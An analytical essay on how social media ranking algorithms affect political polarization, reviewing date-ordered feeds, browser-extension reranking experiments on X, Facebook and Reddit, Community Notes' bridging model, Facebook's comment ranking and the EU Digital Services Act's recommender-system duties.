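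Other experiments have changed people's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who left Facebook entirely in 2018 became less politically polarized. Date order is a weaker intervention because users still see most of the same accounts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares the null results with experiments that reduced affective polarization by reranking posts according to their tone or content. The weighted Meta results could not have ruled out reductions of that size.

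### The same results under three goals

A company, a public-information campaigner and a peacebuilder could agree on every number in these studies and still disagree about date order.

| Effect of date order | Retention | An informed public | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time on Facebook, 10% less on Instagram | Worse | Depends on what replaces it | No fixed sign |
| More untrustworthy content on Facebook | None by itself | Worse | Unclear |
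| 43% smaller share of uncivil content on Facebook | None by itself | None by itself | Better, if relations follow |
| More posts from news organizations on X | None by itself | Probably better | Unclear |
| No detectable change in political knowledge (Meta) | None by itself | No measured gain or loss | None by itself |
| No detectable change in affective polarization | None by itself | None by itself | No measured gain or loss |

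Date order also reduces retention, which is distinct from time spent. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept users on date-ordered feeds for months or years, and that those users came back substantially less. At a company where a loss of 0.1% in daily use could reportedly end a project, date order could not have become the default.

Whether date order helps inform the public depends on the platform and the metric. On Facebook it raised the share of untrustworthy content, although the emergency measures probably inflated the difference. On X it raised the share of posts from news organizations from 11% to 27%. Neither figure measures what people learned, and the reshare experiment shows that exposure can be a misleading proxy for knowledge. It was a success when judged by untrustworthy content but a failure when judged by what people knew. A short quiz is a better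 metric for this goal, even though it costs more than counting links.

The results of date order are disappointing for bridging, but they don't show that it fails. Uncivil content fell on Facebook, which is encouraging, and the audit of Twitter found something similar, but users' feelings did not become warmer within three months. A platform pursuing bridging would have no reason to prefer either direction for the shift in opinions on X. It might still worry that its ranking was changing opinions at all, especially if the people affected didn't know.

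Date order, which was not designed to improve relations between groups, removes both the rewards for provocative posts and the penalties for abusive ones, and it favors whoever posts most often. A platform that wanted to test whether ranking can improve those relations would learn more by changing only how it treats hostile posts.

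## Reranking experiments aimed at political hostility

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, two research teams tested much narrower changes than sorting feeds by date. They kept the platforms' own ranking but moved, added or replaced posts based on their content. Neither team needed a platform's permission, because both altered the feeds inside participants' browsers.

### How the extension works

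When someone opens X on a computer, the browser requests a batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch before the browser displays it and send the posts' text to the researchers' server. A language model or another classifier there scores each post, and the server returns the posts in a new order for the browser to display. Beckwith compares the tool to an ad blocker in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*.

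Rerouting the posts makes pages load more slowly, which could itself put people off. Both teams therefore rerouted the control group's posts in the same way and returned them in their original order.

Reranking feeds with a browser extension has limits that a platform's own engineers wouldn't face. The extension can rearrange only the few dozen posts the platform has already sent. Researchers can add posts they have collected elsewhere, but they can't search everything the platform might have shown. The extension doesn't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens. It also changes only participants' feeds, so publishers and politicians have no reason to write differently, and participants' friends keep sharing what the usual ranking shows them.

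Recruitment is also expensive. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the larger of the two experiments, Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get fewer than 10,000 who kept the extension for at least a week.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, report an experiment on 1,256 American X users. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how they identified hostile posts. A language model first picked out posts about politics, social issues or the news. It then counted how many of eight attitudes each post expressed:

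- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The list of attitudes comes from the megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues. A post had to express at least four of them to count as hostile, so a simple insult to the other party might not qualify. Even so, about 11% of the posts participants saw before any reranking were hostile.

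The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. Both lasted ten days, with three days of the ordinary feed followed by seven days of treatment. In the first, the extension moved hostile posts far enough down the feed that people had to keep scrolling to reach them. Chenyan Jia, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News (*New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*) that the team avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship. Few people scrolled that far, and exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% relative to the control group.

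In the second experiment, the extension raised exposure to hostile posts by 23%. It did this by taking posts that matched the reader's politics from other participants' feeds and inserting roughly one for every 30 posts.

| Outcome, compared with control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, final survey (0–100) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
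| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% → 4.15%, not significant | 4.48% → 5.46%, not significant |
| Share of posts reposted | 0.74% → 0.46%, not significant | 0.52% → 1.07%, not significant |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In the final survey, both intervals come close to including zero, so neither result would be very convincing alone. But the two experiments had different participants, and both results went in the predicted direction. If hostile posts had no effect on warmth, chance would produce a pair of results like this less than once in 3,000 attempts. Participants also probably didn't guess what the researchers wanted to hear, since 74% said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting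 their experience.

The two treatments had similar effects despite very different doses. Participants normally saw about 17 hostile posts a day. The first treatment removed about 15 of them, while the second added only about four. Perhaps hostile posts do more harm when they match the reader's own views, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

The effects on anger and sadness were probably brief, because the final survey, which covered the previous week, showed no significant change in emotions. Participants took it the day after the treatment ended, so it can't show how long the warmer feelings lasted.

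Date-ordered feeds on Facebook also reduced uncivil content but did not detectably change affective polarization. This may be because the reduction was much smaller, at 1.4% of the feed compared with about 10% here, though the two studies defined hostility differently.

Piccardi and colleagues conclude in the preprint that any effect on engagement is probably small, because none of the differences was significant. Their data can't really support this. People shown fewer hostile posts liked a 16% smaller share of posts than the control group and reposted a 38% smaller share. The study was too small to distinguish these differences from chance, but they would matter a great deal to a platform if they were real. The Decoder's article on the published version, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer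 likes.

Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. A platform might therefore be able to replace hostile posts with moderate ones without losing much engagement, though this finding comes from an exploratory analysis of what people happened to see.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a contest for researchers to propose new ranking algorithms. A panel of academics judged the entries, and the organizers built three of them. They added two of their own, based on the Perspective API, a widely used comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each algorithm was tested on roughly 1,300 to 1,450 users, and the control group had about 2,700.

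| Ranker | What it does to the feed | Which posts it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reorders posts and comments | Those that score high on reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reorders posts and comments | The same, with deductions for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political 20% of posts | Posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California |
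| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts about political or social issues | Posts on such issues that a language model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | Inserts news, up to 15% of a user's daily posts | Stories on topics the user already sees, from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum |

The two Perspective rankers differ only in the deductions. The second uses the formula

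score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "bridging" is the average of the six positive scores, "persuasion" covers manipulative qualities such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and "toxicity" covers insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a moving but furious post about a hospital closure scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity, while a polite question about the closure scores 0.3, 0 and 0. The first ranker puts the furious post on top. The second gives it 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and puts the question on top.

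These scores are only as accurate as the classifiers that produce them. The team had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments.

Diverse Approval has a similar weakness because it uses a language model's estimates instead of people's actual approval. The model rates, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, and the method accepts posts that get at least 3 for both. The team did not systematically check these ratings, so the experiment is a limited test of diverse approval itself.

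Challenging Stereotypes also uses what researchers call surprising validators. These are sources that usually share a user's views but disagree with the user on the point being made. For example, a conservative might see a conservative commentator praising a Democrat.

### What changed

Participants took a survey when they joined, another in the week before the election on 5 November, and a third in the days before the inauguration on 20 January. The first table combines all five rankers. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors Stray and colleagues report.

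| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization index | −0.027 standard deviations | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Thermometer gap | −1.5 points | −3.0 to 0.1 |
| General social trust (0–100) | +1.7 points | 0.1 to 3.3 |
| User-experience index | −0.038 standard deviations | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Empathy with the other side | None detected | −0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations |
| Support for partisan violence | None detected | −0.02 to 0.06 standard deviations |
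| Well-being | None detected | −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations |
| News knowledge | None detected | −0.11 to 0.07 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | −0.34 to −0.05 |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | 0.17 to 0.47 |

The table below shows the results for each ranker, with figures significant at the 5% level in bold. The first three columns are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes a day.

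| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Social trust | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **+0.097** | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.041 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.078 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
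| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | +0.068 | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarization are negative, which is some evidence that the approach works in general. But each has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the differences between rankers could easily be chance and aren't good evidence that adding news works while diverse approval doesn't.

Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured lasting "equilibrium" effects, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking. The timing of the surveys makes this less certain. Three of the rankers started in early October on X and Reddit but not until 21 October on Facebook, about one to two weeks before the pre-election survey. The published estimates combine that survey with the January one, which had about a third fewer responses.

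### Whether the rankers bridged

The polarization index combines the thermometer gap with a similar gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. People's feelings about the other side improved by 0.025 standard deviations, while their feelings about their own side worsened by 0.028. Taken at face value, slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people liking their own side less.

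Only the warmer feelings toward the other side count as bridging. The interval for that result, −0.008 to 0.058, includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rankers made people warmer to their opponents, although most of the interval is positive.

The other measures of relations gave mixed results. Social trust rose, which is encouraging because cooling toward one's own party can't explain that result as easily. The trust slider ran from 0 ("Most people can be trusted") to 100 ("You can't be too careful"), so the team presumably reversed the answers before reporting a rise. Empathy, the measure closest to the "understanding" part of bridging, didn't detectably change.

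Support for partisan violence didn't detectably change either, though the estimate was a slight increase. If a platform used this measure as a guardrail and allowed a rise of at most 0.1 standard deviations, the five rankers together would pass. They would narrowly fail with a limit of 0.05, because the data don't rule out a rise that large.

The clearest survey result is that the user-experience index got worse. The index measures whether people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes, and after a Bonferroni correction for ten, this result would remain significant (p ≈ 0.002) but the fall in polarization would not (p ≈ 0.02). That is a strict standard for polarization, which four of the five rankers were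 specifically designed to reduce. Even so, the evidence that the rankers reduced polarization is much weaker than the evidence that they worsened user experience.

Most of the annoyance came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions, and that these rankers may have replaced posts people valued. The last explanation fits only Challenging Stereotypes, since Add News removed no posts. Add News was originally meant to inform people, but its users did no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones.

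Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best candidate for a platform pursuing bridging. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, raised social trust, and had no detectable effect on user experience. The platform should test it again before relying on those numbers, because the best of five noisy results is probably partly due to luck.

### Two and a half years of polarization

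Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point reduction with the growth of the thermometer gap in the United States, which has averaged about 0.6 points a year over four decades. The reduction equals about two and a half years of that growth. Piccardi and colleagues make the same kind of comparison and equate the effect of a single week of treatment with about three years of growth.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison makes the effect sound larger and more certain than it is. The interval for the 1.5-point reduction runs from a reversal of about five years of change to a trivial increase in the gap. The average gap among participants was about 40 points, so the reduction is less than 4% of it. If half of the narrowing came from people cooling toward their own party, it would not restore how citizens felt two and a half years earlier.

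The comparison also sets a one-off shift against a continuing trend. If every American got the new ranking and the gap fell by 1.5 points, but whatever drives the trend continued, the gap would return to its starting level in two and a half years. That delay would still be worth having, particularly from a change that costs little and can run indefinitely, but it wouldn't stop the trend. Stray and colleagues themselves write that changes to platform algorithms alone won't solve polarization.

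The researchers also argue that a platform would get a larger effect than they did, because it could change feeds on phones and because creators would adapt. The point about phones is reasonable. The extension didn't change participants' phone apps, and on computers they spent an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms. If the effect grows with exposure, changing every feed should increase it. Adaptation by creators could strengthen or weaken the effect. Politicians might write more constructively, or they might learn to add touching personal stories to their attacks.

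### Whether engagement has to suffer

The team announced its results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Across the three platforms combined, active time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, but the change was not significant at the 5% level. The confidence interval ranges from a fall of nearly 5% to almost no change.

The changes were larger on individual platforms. Based on the paper's averages, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by about 11% on X. The rise on X suggests that its ranking was not maximizing even the time people spent there. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume platforms have already found the best trade-off between profit and social benefit.

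These figures may not represent all five rankers, because they almost exactly match the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective rankers alone. An average over all five should look different, since Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. The mismatch probably arises because the statistical model compares people who joined at the same time and were the same number of days into treatment on any given date. The two Perspective rankers began a month before the other three, and the control group was assigned the earlier start date, so most users of the other three have no matching controls. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

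The experiment also changed all three platforms at once. Someone who found Facebook duller might have spent more time on X instead, in which case part of X's gain came from Facebook. A company adopting one of these rankers on its own could get a different result. The extension also could not detect whether people who disliked the new desktop feed switched to their phones.

More time on a platform isn't necessarily a good sign. Bing's users searched more when a bug made its results worse, and here too, time on X rose while users reported worse experiences. Retention would be more informative than time spent.

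The average change in total time also combines different results for the two parties. Time fell by about 0.7 minutes a day among Republicans and people leaning Republican, but hardly changed among Democrats. This difference is not quite significant, but a platform would want to know about it before launching such a change, since driving away one party's supporters would work against the goal of bringing the parties together.

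The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that some rankers reduced polarization slightly without a large loss of total time spent. It doesn't show that Facebook could adopt them without losing engagement, since time spent there fell by about 7%.

### Do the two experiments agree?

Stray and colleagues call their 1.5 points similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi's team found, and say that this line of research may be producing replicable results. But the 2.1 points are a rise in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points are a narrowing of the gap in warmth between the two parties. If about half of that narrowing came from greater warmth toward the other party, the comparable figure is around 0.7 points, a third of the earlier effect.

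The later experiment's smaller effect is not surprising. Piccardi's participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, had agreed to use it only through the website, and had to have at least 5% political content in their feeds. The later experiment reached people for far less time, and four of its five rankers promoted good posts without specifically penalizing hostile ones. The fifth penalized hostility and had one of the two largest effects. So the two studies are compatible, and together they make it more likely that hostile posts affect how people see their political opponents.

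The two studies are not fully independent, since Martin Saveski and Michael Bernstein co-wrote both. Much of the later result may also come from X. Among participants who hadn't used X before the rankers started, the polarization effect was only −0.015 standard deviations and not significant, although adding light users of X brought it back to −0.027. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, in a commentary that Beckwith quotes, warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Jia's team has made its extension open-source, so other groups can run the same test elsewhere.

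An experiment by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues tested how an engagement-based feed and one designed to diversify the extreme content people see affected users' beliefs about each other (Northwestern University, 2026). The engagement feed made users think their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. Those users also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts and made those estimates more accurate, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before.

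This suggests another route to bridging, in which people learn that others dislike the hostility too. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers no support for a closely related idea, since its rankers did not change how much violence people thought the other side would condone. People shown Brady's engagement feed also posted, liked and shared much as people in the other conditions did, so changing what people believe does not necessarily change what they write.

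## Approval across opposing groups as a metric

The Diverse Approval ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a language model to predict which posts Republicans and Democrats would value. X and Facebook have used people's own ratings and reactions to find content that opposing groups both approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn expect such approval to correlate with accuracy and good faith, and think an unexpected ally can make people reconsider their views. They caution that the evidence for using such approval as a sign of bridging is limited.

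### Who approves and how many approve

Take two posts, each rated by two groups of equal size.

| Post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Mean | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the two groups' approval rates gives 50% both for post A, which 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 approve of, and for post B, which half of each group approves of. Scoring each post by its lower rate puts B far ahead, at 50% to 10%. The choice of metric matters even more when one group is larger. If group 1 supplies 80% of the ratings, A has 74% approval overall and B still has 50%, so a plain vote count would favour the divisive post.

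Ranking by the lower rate gives the less enthusiastic group something close to a veto. A post with 95% approval in one group and 45% in the other would rank below B, even though more people like it.

Platforms can use the same idea to score people. YourView, an Australian website for debating policy before the 2013 federal election, raised participants' credibility scores when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments.

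To calculate the lower approval rate, a platform has to know who belongs to which group. X and Facebook infer from past behaviour who tends to differ from whom, rather than sorting people by party.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets X users write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When Twitter began testing the feature in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, it recommended a note if at least 84% of the ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced this rule. It predicts every rating as a sum:

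predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a global average that reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater term is higher for lenient raters. The two viewpoints are numbers that can be positive or negative, and their product raises the prediction when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. The note term covers the support that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

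The model estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts with a mostly empty table of ratings and finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings it has. People who rate notes alike end up with similar viewpoint numbers, so the scale captures whatever divides the raters most.

The fitting procedure also penalizes large numbers, and the penalty is five times greater on the note term than on the viewpoints (0.15 versus 0.03). The model therefore uses viewpoint to explain a note's support wherever it can. For example, suppose μ is 0.2, raters are neither lenient nor strict, and each rater's viewpoint is either +0.5 or −0.5. Two notes each get only "helpful" ratings.

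| Who rated the note | Note term | Product of viewpoints | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people at +0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Equal numbers at +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |

Both notes have 100% approval, but only the one with support from both sides appears, because X requires a note term of at least 0.40. Viewpoint can't explain that note's support, because any viewpoint value for the note that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other.

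The note term is based on the average of the two sides' approval rates, not on the lower rate, because the model attributes the gap between the sides to viewpoint. If posts A and B were notes with equal numbers of raters from each side, both would get a note term of 0.26. Notes need support from both sides because the threshold is high. In this example, the two rates have to average at least 66%, so a note with unanimous support on one side still needs 32% on the other. A note with rates of 95% and 40% would appear, even though one with 60% on both sides would not.

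The original system also filtered its raters. It fitted the model once, removed people whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and fitted it again. This filter and a similar one for people who wrote poor notes removed about half of the raters. The filter is meant to exclude careless or malicious people, but it could also exclude people with an unusual viewpoint, which would make agreement easier to find.

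*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X still uses this core model, with further checks, and that Meta uses the same approach. Meta's *Community Notes* page tells users that how contributors have rated things is one clue to whether their views differ. X publishes its code and ratings, which *Request a Note* (2025) used to reproduce 99.7% of the published note statuses.

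### Whether the notes work

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes by showing survey respondents a potentially misleading tweet with or without its note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the new kind of model made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. In April 2022, the reduction was about 26%. The team had used the December survey to choose its algorithm, so the December result is probably partly due to chance, and the April figure is more reliable.

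Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The new model's notes scored about 3 percentage points higher than the older methods' notes among Democrats and 10 points higher among Republicans. The gain was larger in the group that liked the notes less, as one would hope from a system that rewards support across viewpoints.

The same survey also asked whether the tweet was accurate, and the notes had no significant effect on the answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that people can accept that a claim is false and still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. A team that had asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the notes had no effect.

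In a separate A/B test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Evidence about how notes affect a post's total spread is less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

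The delay before notes appear could account for such a difference. Suppose a note cuts reposts by 61% from the moment it appears, but 80% of the reposts have already happened. The post's total spread then falls by only 12%. If one misleading post in ten gets a note, the spread of all misleading posts falls by about 1%. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a fast note, which contributors rated helpful about three hours after someone proposed it, but a widely shared post can reach much of its audience in that time.

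Most Community Notes never appear on X. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared, so about 7% of the notes stayed up. In data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had helpful status, although 59.7% of all ratings were "helpful". Another 88% of the notes still needed more ratings or more agreement.

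The low share is partly deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues cared more about keeping bad notes out than about showing every good one. A lower threshold would display more notes, and sooner, but with less agreement behind them. Whether 8% is too low depends on how many of the other notes are accurate, which neither approval nor the share displayed measures.

The disappearances suggest that agreement among a note's first raters may not last once everyone can see the note. After X displayed a note, the number of ratings rose sharply. People who usually rated like the note's author became more supportive, while people who usually rated differently became more negative. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users.

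Notes also seem to have little effect on the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users whose posts received a displayed note with users whose notes never appeared. Corrected users also seem to keep their followers' loyalty, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025). The review *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes can even draw attention to a misleading post and bring the user who posted it new followers. Notes also make the replies angrier.

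These measures point in different directions, and they bear differently on informing readers and on bridging.

| Measure | Result | Informing readers | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a misleading claim | About 26% lower | Better | None by itself |
| Belief that the tweet is accurate | No significant change | No measured gain | None by itself |
| Likes and retweets by people who see the note | 25–34% lower | Better | None by itself |
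| Notes ever displayed | About 10% | Worse if good notes stay hidden | Unclear |
| Displayed notes that later disappear | About 30% | Worse if they were accurate | Worse, since raters have split |
| Tone of replies to the post | Angrier | None by itself | Worse |

Community Notes is the best-known bridging algorithm, but researchers have mostly evaluated it as a way to correct misinformation. It selects notes that opposing groups agree on, and it can do that well without making those groups trust each other more. The finding of angrier replies is the closest to a measure of relations between the groups. It is a bad sign, although the anger may be directed at the post's author rather than the other side.

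*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) comes closer to bridging by comparing ratings from before and after 28 February 2022, when the platform switched to the new model. The comparison can't easily isolate the model's effect because Russia had invaded Ukraine four days earlier, which probably changed what people were writing notes about. Even if ratings did become less polarized, that wouldn't show that the raters liked each other better.

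### Facebook's comment ranking

Facebook applied a similar idea to comments. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2020 internal study that found that content that a politically diverse audience engages with "tends to have much higher quality" than content with a politically uniform audience. The signs of quality included less engagement with bullying and more helpful and respectful language.

*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg, Acosta-Navas et al., 2024) reports that Facebook began using diverse engagement to rank comments in 2021, after internal experiments. When comments with positive reactions from diverse users were ranked higher, views of bullying comments fell and users reported fewer violations of the platform's rules. Users also described political comments with this kind of support as "healthier" and "good for the community". Comment views rose by 0.69%, a large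 increase for such tests, so Facebook apparently didn't have to give up engagement.

Facebook judged the change by its existing quality and integrity metrics, and by those it was a success. Less bullying is worth having whatever else happens. But the metrics describe comments, not how groups regard each other. A ranking that favours comments everyone likes could push down both insults and good arguments that only one side likes. Bullying would still fall, but opponents might learn less about each other.

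Diverse engagement may also be linked to quality partly because selecting for likes from both sides filters out insults. An insult aimed at one party will get few likes from that party's supporters. A toxicity classifier might achieve much the same result. To show that diverse approval adds something, Facebook would have to compare it with a ranking that only demoted toxic comments.

It is also unclear how political the diversity was. Facebook measured the difference between two users with World2Vec, a model that turns each person's social connections and past activity into a list of numbers. The numbers don't directly encode political views, so some of the differences could be unrelated to politics, such as the difference between librarians and people who like fishing.

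To measure relations between opposing groups, Goldberg and colleagues suggest surveying people about how they see the other side, or tracking how often they respond positively to its posts and how often they look for negative content about it. Facebook could have added a feeling thermometer to its comment experiments, although detecting a small change would have taken a very large survey.

### Objections and replies

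Content that pleases both sides may be as trivial as the puppy videos mentioned earlier. Community Notes is partly protected from this because contributors write notes about posts they consider misleading. Wojcik and colleagues still acknowledge that, in an extreme case, the system might work well only on trivial topics, but they reply that it has produced high-quality notes on contentious political and health questions. That may be true, but notes on those subjects are also the most likely to disappear.

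Feeds and comment sections don't have this protection. Goldberg and colleagues expect the best results from combining diverse approval with measures of content, such as whether a comment contains a reasoned argument. But writers could learn to imitate those qualities, for example with sarcastic displays of curiosity.

Prejudice shared by opposing groups is harder to deal with. Suppose 70% of the left and 70% of the right approve of a post that demeans a minority, but only 5% of the minority do. The lowest group approval rate is 70% if the platform compares only left and right, but 5% if it counts the minority as a third group. If the minority supplies 4% of all ratings, its objections reduce overall approval only from 70% to about 67%, so a model fitted to the main division among raters could easily fail to detect them.

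To add the third group, a platform would have to identify its members, and many companies would rather not infer people's religion or ethnicity, for good privacy reasons. Both sides can also share a factual error, and Wojcik and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy. Their survey shows that selected notes inform people on average, but this is little evidence about notes that appeal to a prejudice both sides share.

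Organized raters are another threat. The Columbia Journalism Review article describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its own posts as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about 24 hours. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused this, since ordinary opponents also rate notes down once they are visible. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and another.

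Requiring support from both sides makes it harder to promote a note by sheer numbers, because a thousand people with the same viewpoint can't supply the other side's support. But it may make a note easier to block. In the worked example, a note with unanimous support on one side disappears if approval on the other falls below 32%. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could also fake agreement between viewpoints, and they report that X has introduced countermeasures. X's other defences include allowing time to collect more ratings before a note's status becomes final, and checking for groups of accounts that rate together.

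The remaining objection concerns the single scale of viewpoints. Imagine a country divided both by region and by party, where a note has these approval rates:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 30% |
| South | 90% | 30% |

If the left and right are equally large in each region, 60% of raters in both the north and the south approve of the note. A model that places raters on a north-south scale would therefore classify the note as having broad agreement, even though the left approves of it three times as often as the right.

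Goldberg and colleagues point out that the model doesn't assume a left-right divide, so its scale can adapt to the people who use it. That answers the charge that the system exports American politics, but a single scale still can't represent two divides at once. In the American pilot, adding a second viewpoint factor only reduced the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew, and said it was unclear whether their results would hold outside the United States. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official model still uses one factor, to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones).

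Overfitting is a reasonable concern when many notes have only a few ratings, and half the notes in the pilot had four or fewer. But a platform can use a survey, rather than a more complicated model, to find out whether its notes bridge a particular divide. Twitter's survey compared Democrats with Republicans directly, and the same survey could compare regions, religions or language groups in any country where enough people answer.

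## Who sets the goal and who sees the results

Twitter chose to survey Democrats and Republicans about its notes and publish the results. In most other cases, outsiders depend on leaked documents, tests that companies agreed to publish, or researchers who altered feeds without a platform's help. Companies could usually keep results they disliked private, and they also decided what counted as a good result. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to demand disclosure, but they have been more cautious about telling companies what to aim for.

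### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Six of its articles directly concern recommender systems.

| Article | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender systems in its terms of service |
| 34 | Assess the risks its service poses to society, at least once a year |
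| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting its recommender systems |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user |
| 40 | Give regulators and vetted researchers access to data |

Article 34 lists the interests at stake, including civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. For each risk, a platform must consider how the design of its recommender systems contributes, allowing for differences between regions and languages. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request.

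The article doesn't prescribe a metric for any of these interests. Damage to civic discourse could mean false claims about how to vote, contempt between parties, or people being too intimidated to post. There is a good case for leaving the choice of metric open. The difference in how warmly people rate two parties would mean little in a country with eight parties, and any number that every platform had to improve would become a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). But leaving the choice open also lets each platform choose the evidence about itself.

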